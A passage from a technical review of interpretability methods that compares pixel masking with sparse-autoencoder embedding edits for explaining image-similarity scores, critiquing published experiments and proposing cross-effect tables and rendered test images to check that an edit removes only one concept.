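This test only partly answers the objection. It can show how mild a pixel edit must be to disturb the embeddings as little as subtraction does, but a blur at strength 0.1 leaves most of the truck visible, so it isn't a fair substitute for removing the truck. A fair comparison would match the edits by how much of the truck they remove. For example, one could train a separate classifier to detect trucks in embeddings, adjust both edits until each lowers the classifier's confidence by the same amount, and compare the distances.

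Staying close to real embeddings also doesn't show that an edit isolated a single concept. If the embeddings were shuffled among the images, the Wasserstein distance between the edited and real embeddings would be zero and every edited embedding would match a real one, but most images would have the embedding of a different picture.

The collages can't test whether an edit isolates one concept from others in the same pixels, because each concept has its own quarter. The researchers chose this layout so that co-localised concepts wouldn't be a problem for the pixel edits. That makes the comparison of distances fairer, but it leaves the main reason for preferring embedding edits untested. The garments in VITON-HD do have co-localised concepts, such as colour and pattern, but the experiments on them measured only the distance from real embeddings and how well importances predict the score. They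 didn't check whether subtracting the stripes of a red shirt leaves its red unchanged.

Such a check needs pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built two synthetic collections of such pairs, synCUB and synCOCO, to check whether the directions of a sparse autoencoder correspond to concepts that people have labelled. In a similarity test, the embedding of the second picture in each pair could show what a clean edit to the first picture's embedding should produce.

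### Swapping concepts between two collages

In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues tested whether the directions represent the concepts well enough to exchange them. If one collage contains a truck and the other a car, they subtract the truck from the first embedding and add the car from the second, and do the reverse for the other embedding:

a′ = a − truck in a + car in b

b′ = b − car in b + truck in a

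A perfect swap turns each embedding into the other, so the similarity score stays the same. The researchers swapped one, two or three concepts. The median change in cosine similarity was within 10% for every kind of autoencoder, as were nearly all the results for Euclidean distance. Top-K autoencoders came closest to the original scores. The researchers don't expect a perfect match, because the concepts carry no information about which quarter a picture occupies.

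However, the score also stays the same if the swap does nothing. Let a = (1, 0, 1) and b = (0, 1, 1), where the numbers stand for truck, car and a dog that both collages contain. Their cosine is 0.50 both before the swap and after a complete one. A half-finished swap turns both embeddings into (0.5, 0.5, 1) and raises the cosine to 1. The test therefore detects some incomplete swaps, but a perfect dictionary and one whose directions are too short to have a noticeable effect would both pass.

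Comparing a′ with the original b would solve this. In the example, their cosine rises from 0.50 to 1 after a complete swap and stays at 0.50 if nothing changes.

### Removing a shared concept

The next experiment used 3,000 pairs of collages with up to four concepts in common. The researchers subtracted shared concepts from one image of each pair, which should make the images less similar. Their cosine similarity fell in more than 90% of pairs. The table also gives the drop in the simple model, where each collage consists of four equal, perpendicular concepts.

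| Concepts in common | Measured drop in cosine | Pairs in which it fell | Drop in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 95% | 13% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 93% | 23% |
| 2 | 14.0% | 92% | 42% |
| 1 | 20.9% | 91% | 100% |

Similarity falls, as expected, and each shared concept matters more when the collages share fewer of them. But the drops are much smaller than in the model. When two collages have only one concept in common, removing it leaves almost 80% of their similarity. Some of the remaining similarity probably comes from properties that all the collages have, such as the grid layout, and some from related classes such as trucks and cars. Subtraction may also remove only part of the concept, which would help explain its low distance scores.

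The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it includes no results for masks on the same pairs. It also leaves out concepts that only one collage contains, such as the truck in the earlier example. Without knowing how often removing such a concept lowers the score, we can't treat a drop as proof that the removed concept was shared.

### Predicting the score from the importances

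The experiment that seems to favour embedding edits most strongly uses regression. Roberts and colleagues took 3,000 random pairs of images and calculated the importance of every concept for each pair. They fitted a linear regression to 80% of the pairs and used it to predict the similarity scores of the remaining 20%. If the importances contain the information that determines the score, the predictions should be accurate.

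Accuracy was measured by R², which is 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average score and negative for worse ones. The blur method calculates importances the same way as subtraction but blurs pixels instead of editing the embedding. CSIM multiplies the two images' coefficients for each concept, and the gradient method adds the gradients of the two images.

| Method | R² for cosine | R² for negative Euclidean distance |
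|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| CSIM | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gradients | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Blur | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Subtraction has the best result for both scores, but the figures don't all come from dictionaries of the same size. Those for subtraction and blur use 1,500 concepts, whereas CSIM's 0.88 and 0.85 match its results with 500. The full results for cosine show how much this matters:

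| Concepts in the dictionary | Subtraction | Blur | CSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.80 | −866 |
| 1,500 | 0.94 | 0.73 | −6,779 |
| 2,000 | −14.81 | 0.66 | −419,202 |

With 500 concepts for every method, subtraction still performs best, but its lead over blur narrows from 0.21 to 0.13. The researchers tested the methods on different pairs of images and intend to correct this in the final version.

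At 2,000 concepts, subtraction's R² collapses to −14.81 for cosine and −230 for Euclidean distance. The regression is a likely cause. It has to estimate about 2,000 weights from 2,400 training pairs, so it can fit chance patterns. Under textbook assumptions, estimating p weights from n pairs increases the variance of the prediction error by a factor of

1 + p / (n − p − 1)

This is 1.04 for 100 concepts, 1.26 for 500 and 6.01 for 2,000. Sparse importances make the problem worse, because if a concept occurs in only one training pair, that pair alone determines its weight, and a test pair with a lot of the concept can get an absurd prediction. Blurring changes the score at least slightly for almost any concept, which may be why its results decline more gradually.

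A high R² doesn't show that the importances are correct either. If the dictionary rebuilds both embeddings exactly, the completeness theorem implies that a regression can predict every dot product perfectly by weighting each importance by one half. The earlier dictionary with the mixtures C and D would therefore get an R² of 1, even though it moved all the credit to C.

Subtraction keeps much of this advantage when similarity is measured by the cosine, because the cosine is nearly proportional to the dot product if embeddings have similar lengths. The theorem doesn't cover blurring, because each blurred image passes through the whole network again. When two concepts have overlapping heatmaps, the blur method also blurs some of the same pixels for both, so it can count part of the image twice.

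Fitting a separate weight for each concept hides further mistakes. If a method always reported the importance of stripes under "red" and that of red under "stripes", the regression would swap the two weights and predict the scores equally well. The experiment shows that the importances retain most of the information in the score, but it can't show which concept each importance belongs to.

The experiment supports editing each image in turn and adding the results. With 1,500 concepts, R² for cosine similarity was 0.94 with both sets of edits, but only 0.30 with edits to the query alone and 0.36 with edits to the reference alone. With 500 concepts the difference was smaller, 0.96 with both sets compared with 0.90 for either image alone.

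### Patching the network instead of the pixels

Other direct comparisons come from classification. Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP, which inserts the model's internal vectors for a patch into its run on a blank image, with two simple pixel edits. One pastes the patch's pixels into a blank image, and the other deletes them from the original. All three methods used blocks of 3×3 patches and produced a heatmap.

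The researchers scored the heatmaps by inserting and deleting pixels in order of importance. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Network | Pasting pixels | Deleting pixels | CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 13.9 | 10.9 | 30.8 |
| CLIP-L | 31.5 | 12.0 | 41.5 |
| DINOv2-L | 29.6 | 20.4 | 37.0 |
| DeiT3-L | 31.2 | 18.8 | 33.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 22.7 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
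| ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 47.5 | 49.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 32.0 | 45.6 | 47.1 |
| VGG-16 | 26.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

For pixel pasting with the four transformers at the top of the table, the paper prints differences of 10.6 to 22.2. These are smaller than the differences between its insertion and deletion scores, so the table uses values calculated from those scores. This reduces CAAP's lead, most of all for DeiT3-L, where it is only about 2 points.

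CAAP scores highest on all eight networks, even though the scoring method edits pixels. Its lead over deletion is large for transformers but no more than about 2 points for the four convolutional networks. Izadi and colleagues argue that deleting one patch of an object can have little effect if other patches carry the same evidence. They also suggest that transformers handle off-distribution inputs better, which would make them more suitable for internal edits.

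The advantage doesn't extend to every measure. In one test, the researchers checked whether the highest point of each heatmap fell on the labelled object. For ViT-L, it did in 73% of images with CAAP and 62% with pasted pixels. For DINOv2-L, it did in 41% with CAAP, 52% with pasted pixels and 45% with deletion. CAAP can't separate concepts that share a patch, and none of these tests required it to.

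*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* also compared the two kinds of edit on the same 100 images in its experiment turning sorrels into zebras. It reports realism, similarity to the original, and COUT, which measures how concentrated a change is (higher is better). Without a mask, pixel edits scored 0.51 on COUT and latent edits 0.56. With a mask from integrated gradients, pixel edits fell to 0.07 and latent edits stayed at 0.53. The best latent mask raised the score to 0.81, so the choice of mask made more difference than moving the edit into latent space. Since the latent space was an image autoencoder's, this is only indirect evidence about embedding edits.

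### A result in favour of masking

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared masking with two methods based on concept vectors, TCAV and PCBM, on classifiers trained on celebrity faces and on everyday scenes. Masking matched the paper's reference values better than either method. TCAV is the method that wrongly credited colour in the experiment with coloured bars. PCBM trains a simpler substitute for the classifier and uses the substitute's weight for each concept as that concept's importance.

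The researchers ranked concepts by importance and measured the rank correlation with the reference values. For faces, the correlation was 0.42 to 0.62 for masking, 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV, and 0.14 to 0.29 for PCBM. For everyday scenes, it was 0.26 to 0.34 for masking, below 0.12 for TCAV, and below 0.22 for PCBM. Masking had the highest correlation for all three classifiers on both collections.

But the reference values also come from masking. To obtain them, Tokas and colleagues blacked out the labelled region of a concept in 100 images and averaged the drop in the class probability. If a black patch on the hair changes the prediction because it hides the hairstyle, both the reference and the masking method attribute the change to "blond hair". A method that correctly separated the colour from the style would then seem less accurate. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that using masking for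 both could inflate their result, and ran another experiment to address this.

Neither competing method removes a concept from an embedding and measures the difference, so the result isn't direct evidence against subtraction. It does show that the choice of reference can determine which kind of method performs better.

The method also uses both spaces to choose a fill. It finds the image patches that best match a text description of the concept, typically about 7% of them, and tries seven ways of filling them. One reverses the hue and leaves the brightness and texture alone, so it can change a shirt's colour without hiding its stripes. For each fill, the method subtracts the edited image's SigLIP embedding from the original's. It keeps the fill whose difference has the highest cosine with the concept's direction. A cosine of 1 would mean that the edit changed the embedding only along that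 direction. A lower cosine can mean that the edit also changed something else, provided the direction represents only one concept.

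## How to check that only one concept changed, and which method to use

A cross-effect table shows which other concepts an edit changed, whereas a cosine with the concept's direction shows only roughly where the edit moved the embedding. Each row of the table is a concept that someone tried to remove, each column is a concept measured afterwards, and each entry is the share of the column's concept that disappeared. If an edit has isolation, its row is near 1 on the diagonal, where the row and column are the same concept, and near 0 everywhere else.

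### A worked table for each kind of edit

To fill in the table, one needs a detector for each concept, which is a small classifier that recognises the concept from an embedding. The same detectors can judge both kinds of edit, because a masked picture and a subtraction both end in an embedding. One runs each detector before and after the edit and calculates

share removed = (before − after) / (before − baseline)

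where the baseline is the detector's average output for images without the concept. A share of 0 means that the concept is unchanged, 1 means that it has gone, and a negative value means that the edit strengthened it. The output should be the detector's raw score, because a probability close to 1 barely moves until much of the concept has disappeared.

The next two tables use invented numbers for a red striped shirt with a plain red collar. In the first table, one mask covers the body of the shirt and is used for both red and stripes, and another covers the collar.

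| Concept masked | Red removed | Stripes removed | Collar removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Stripes | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Collar | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The second table is for subtracting a concept direction from the embedding.

| Concept subtracted | Red removed | Stripes removed | Collar removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Stripes | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
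| Collar | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The mask has identical rows for red and stripes, so it can't separate the two concepts. Subtraction separates them but leaves 30% of the stripes behind. For the collar, which has its own pixels, the mask removes more of the concept than subtraction does and has smaller side effects. The best method can therefore differ between concepts in the same picture.

A single summary score would hide this. The average of the diagonal entries minus the average of the other entries is 0.55 for the mask and 0.62 for subtraction, so the two methods look about equally good.

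Mueller and colleagues built a table of this kind for their language models. Besides selectivity, which compares entries along a row, they calculated independence, which compares entries down a column. A concept has low independence if edits aimed at other concepts also change it. Average independence ranged from 0.23 to 0.76, so edits aimed at other concepts together changed a typical concept more than its own edit did. In an image test, a column with large values in every row may mean that the concept overlaps with many others, or that its detector is poor.

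### Detectors that do not share the edit's dictionary

If the detectors use the same dictionary as the edit, the table can look perfect when the edit has failed. The earlier image had the embedding (1, 1), with stripes in the direction (1, 0) and red in the direction (0, 1). Suppose the dictionary learned the mixtures C = (0.71, 0.71) and D = (−0.71, 0.71), and someone named them "stripes" and "red". Removing the embedding's component along C leaves (0, 0). The dictionary's score for "stripes" falls from 1.41 to 0, while its score for "red" stays at 0, so only one concept appears to have changed. Separate detectors for the real concepts would show that both stripes and red had gone.

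Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, ran a deletion test with this weakness. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from three vision models, then trained a linear classifier to recognise 100 image classes from the coefficients. For each class, they zeroed up to 32 of the coefficients with the largest classifier weights and measured how much accuracy on that class fell.

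The drop measures how much the classifier relied on those coefficients, but the class may still be present in the part of the embedding that the dictionary failed to capture. The drop is also measured only for the target class, so an edit that erased every class would score as well as one that erased only the target. The test is more useful for comparing dictionaries. For DINOv3, dictionaries whose directions each responded to a more coherent set of images also had larger drops, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.92.

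Detectors should therefore be trained on the original embeddings and on images that weren't used to train the dictionary. The detectors' training images also need a balanced mix of concepts. Otherwise, a stripe detector may respond partly to long sleeves and wrongly indicate damage to the stripes when an edit removes only the sleeves. Adding a non-linear detector helps because edits such as LEACE stop linear classifiers from detecting a concept but leave some traces of it.

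### Scoring removal and survival together

Several benchmarks already score both what an edit removes and what it leaves intact. An early one for language models is RAVEL, which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built from facts about cities, people, objects, verbs and occupations. They replace part of the model's internal vector for "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo". If that part represents only the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The benchmark has three scores:

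Cause = share of answers about the target attribute that change to the new value

Iso = share of answers about other attributes that stay the same

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

On cities and other entities that the methods had not seen in training, a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6% and replacing the whole vector scored 40.5%. The best method, which learned from labelled examples to change the target and preserve the rest, scored 60.1%. Of these three, only the best method clearly beats an edit that does nothing, which would score about 50% because its Cause would be about 0 and its Iso about 1.

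*SAEBench*, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), includes a measure called targeted probe perturbation, which sets the coefficients most relevant to one class to zero and then tests a separate classifier for each class. The score is the average accuracy loss for the targeted classes minus the average loss for the others, much like the summary score for the invented tables.

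*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found this measure too unreliable for comparing autoencoders. Chanin ran it five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. With 50 coefficients set to zero, the score averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, so two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by about 0.083 to be distinguishable from a single run of each. With 500 coefficients, the scores got worse as the autoencoders were trained for longer. An image test should therefore use many pictures, train each detector several times and report the whole table with its spread.

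In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) tested removal in an image generator, using prompts for 20 objects in 50 artistic styles to make 1,000 pictures. For each object, he regenerated all the pictures with that object's coefficients reduced in one of the generator's layers. Image classifiers that don't use the autoencoder then measured how often the object disappeared from its own 50 pictures, and how often the objects and styles in the other 950 survived. The table compares ESSI, his method for choosing the coefficients, with two earlier methods. He set the edit's strength using either a probe, which is a simple classifier on the layer's internal vectors, or a search that generated pictures at several strengths.

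| Method | Strength chosen by | Object removed | Other objects survive | Styles survive | Average of removal and object survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | Probe | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| SAeUron | Probe | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| CASL | Probe | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| ESSI | Search | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| SAeUron | Search | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| CASL | Search | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

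Baker points out that a useless edit can do well on either score alone. Replacing every picture with noise removes every horse, and leaving every picture untouched preserves everything else. Averaging the two scores keeps both edits from getting a top score, but an edit that does nothing still gets about 0.5, the same as CASL.

High survival scores in this test don't show that an edit can isolate one concept from another that occupies the same pixels. Baker measures survival only in pictures that weren't supposed to contain the object. When he removes the horse from a Fauvist horse picture, he doesn't check whether the picture is still Fauvist. A test for concepts that share pixels would also have to run the style classifier on the 50 edited horse pictures.

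### Separating the edit from the rebuilding

*SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) uses three measures on CLIP embeddings of photographs from 500 ImageNet classes. Its method finds directions on which image and caption embeddings agree, then expresses each image with a sparse set of coefficients. Two of the measures are the ablation drop and the insertion gain. The ablation drop is the fall in a class's probability after its coefficient is set to zero. The insertion gain is the rise in another class's probability after the coefficient is moved to that class.

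The third measure, the residual cosine, shows how the insertion affected the rest of the embedding. It is the cosine between the original embedding with the old class's average direction removed and the edited embedding with the new class's average direction removed. A value of 1 means that the remainder kept its direction.

| Dictionary | Ablation drop | Insertion gain | Residual cosine | Cosine of rebuilt and original embeddings |
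|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoCCA | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| SpLiCE | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Concept activation vectors | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Concept activation vectors have the largest ablation drop but almost no insertion gain. The measures compare the original embedding with one rebuilt from the edited coefficients, so they count rebuilding errors as effects of the edit. The cosine between the rebuilt and original embeddings is only 0.50 (last column), so some of the 0.93 drop may come from rebuilding errors rather than from removing the concept. Such errors may also explain why non-negative factorisation, which builds embeddings from non-negative parts, has the lowest residual cosine even though it barely changed either class.

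We can solve this problem by adding back whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) does in its version of the *SAEBench* tests. Even then, we can't tell from a residual cosine of 0.76 whether the edit disturbed the colour, the background or the pose. A cross-effect table shows whether the edit disturbed each concept that has a detector.

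### Matching edits on how much they remove

A weak edit can score well on side effects, just as it can on distance from real embeddings. Huang and colleagues varied the share of the model's internal features that each method could replace, from about 1% to about 50%. Replacing more features generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. A method can therefore appear to isolate a concept better just because its edits were weaker.

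A fair comparison requires both edits to remove the same share of the target, as with the collages of Roberts and colleagues. In the invented tables, the mask removes 0.95 of the stripes and subtraction removes 0.70. If side effects grow in proportion to the share removed, strengthening the subtraction to 0.95 would raise the loss of red from 0.10 to 0.14 and the loss of the collar from 0.15 to 0.20. The mask removes 0.85 of the red, so subtraction still isolates the stripes far better. When the collar is the target and both edits remove 0.90 of it, subtraction's side effects would total about 0.23, compared with 0.10 for the mask.

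Side effects may not grow in proportion to the strength of an edit, so rerunning the edits at the matched strength is better than rescaling the numbers in the table. Weakening the stronger edit, for instance with a partly transparent patch, is usually safer than strengthening the weaker one. Subtracting more than the full coefficient makes the coefficient negative, and many autoencoders never produce negative coefficients. If subtraction leaves too much of the concept, it is better to look for other directions that also represent it.

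Baker's probe method is a precedent for such matching. It picks the weakest edit that leaves the probe detecting the object in at most 5% of the places where it did before. At that setting, four of the five methods he compared removed the object in 67–72% of the finished pictures, which is a fairly even match but well short of 95%. Later layers and the text prompt can restore what the edit removed. For image similarity, one should therefore match the edits on the final embeddings, from which the system computes the score.

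### Rendered pictures with a known answer

Detectors can miss a change that nobody thought to measure. The strongest test uses computer-rendered pictures, because the software can produce the correct result of changing one concept. For example, rendering a garment in four colours, four patterns and four shapes, with the same camera and lighting, gives 64 pictures. Every colour appears equally often with every pattern and shape, even though the three concepts share the same pixels.

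To test the removal of stripes from a red shirt x, one renders the same red shirt without stripes, x\*, and compares both with a partner image y:

true importance = f(g(x), g(y)) − f(g(x\*), g(y))

Suppose this gives 0.20, masking gives 0.28 and subtraction gives 0.16. Masking is then off by 0.08 and subtraction by 0.04. One should also measure how far each edited embedding is from g(x\*), since a wrong edit can produce the right score by accident. In the first two-number example, an edit that removed half the red along with the stripes gave exactly the same cosine as one that removed only the stripes.

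The software can test colour by turning the shirt from red to blue. The embedding edit should then replace the red coefficient with the blue one, as RAVEL replaces Paris with Tokyo. Setting the red coefficient to zero would measure the effect of removing red without adding blue.

The rendered change also shows how small the side effects can be. An encoder may represent colours slightly differently on plain and striped fabric, so removing the stripes could lower the red detector's output by 5% even though the red in the picture is the same. An embedding edit should then also lower the output by 5%, rather than leave it unchanged. Huang and colleagues found a similar limit in their language model, where none of the five methods that learned from labels could cleanly separate a city's country from its language.

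The synthetic pairs by Klotz and colleagues come close to such a test, and failure on simple renders is a good reason to distrust a method. But a dictionary trained on photographs may encode rendered fabric differently from real cloth, so a method that succeeds on renders still needs to be checked on real photographs.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on whether the target concept shares its pixels with other concepts and whether you have access to the embeddings. The table gives a starting point for six common cases.

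| Case | Method | Control | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate objects, such as a truck and a dog | Mask the object, or delete its tokens in a vision transformer | A control mask of the same size on an irrelevant area | The control lowers the score about as much, or a detector still finds the truck |
| Overlapping objects, such as a person in front of a car | Delete the tokens inside a close outline, or erase the object and paint in what lies behind it | A detector for the other object, and the same outline placed elsewhere | The other object weakens too, or the outline alone affects the score |
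| Attributes of one object, such as stripes and red | Subtract the concept direction from the embedding | A cross-effect table for that object's attributes, and a second training run | Other attributes change, or the importance differs greatly between runs |
| Diffuse concepts, such as youth or artistic style | Edit the embedding along a direction learned from balanced, labelled images | Directions learned from shuffled labels, and detectors for correlated concepts | A shuffled direction has a similar effect, or another concept changes too |
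| A model that accepts only images | Mask objects, and recolour or redraw attributes | A control mask, or a redrawing that should change nothing | The control changes the score |
| An audience that must see the change | Show an edited picture and score that same picture | The embedding edit at a matched strength, and viewers who list every difference they notice | Viewers notice other changes, or the two edits give clearly different scores |

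When objects overlap, subtraction is a useful second test if the dictionary has a direction for each object. It avoids the outline left by a pixel edit, but related objects may share features, as the truck and the car did.

If a company's system accepts images and returns only scores, one can't train detectors on its embeddings. Detectors trained on an openly available encoder's embeddings can still check whether the edited picture has lost the stripes and kept the red. But they can't show how the company's encoder represents either concept, so the cross-effect table then describes the picture more than the system.

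An explanation for customers or a court may need a visible edit even when subtraction isolates the concept better. In that case, the score should be computed from the picture shown. Showing a generated picture beside the importance measured with an embedding edit would suggest that the picture caused the change in score, although the system never processed it.

### When pixel and embedding edits disagree

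Suppose a pixel edit gives the stripes an importance of 0.28 and subtraction gives 0.12. The report should include both figures, the similarity score they refer to, the share of the stripes each edit removed, and each edit's side effects on other concepts. It should also state how much the figures vary between fills and between training runs of the dictionary. Averaging the two figures to 0.20 would be misleading, because there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

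The cross-effect table can often show why the two scores differ. If the pixel edit also removed most of the red, 0.28 measures the combined importance of the red and the stripes, plus any effect of the fill. If subtraction left half the stripes behind, 0.12 is probably too low, and other directions may contain the rest. The pixel score can also be too low, if the encoder still represents the missing concept because of its surroundings.

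If only one edit removes the target cleanly, its figure is the better estimate, and the other should be reported beside it as having failed the check. If both edits pass at the same strength but their figures still disagree, the edits may be comparing the stripes with different alternatives, or changing something that no detector measures. The result should then be reported as a range of 0.12 to 0.28. If the two figures have opposite signs, we can't tell from them whether the stripes made the images more or less alike.

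When neither edit can separate the concepts, one can still report their joint importance. Saying that the red striped fabric contributes 0.25 after correcting for the fill is less specific than giving a figure for the stripes alone, but the mask does support that claim.
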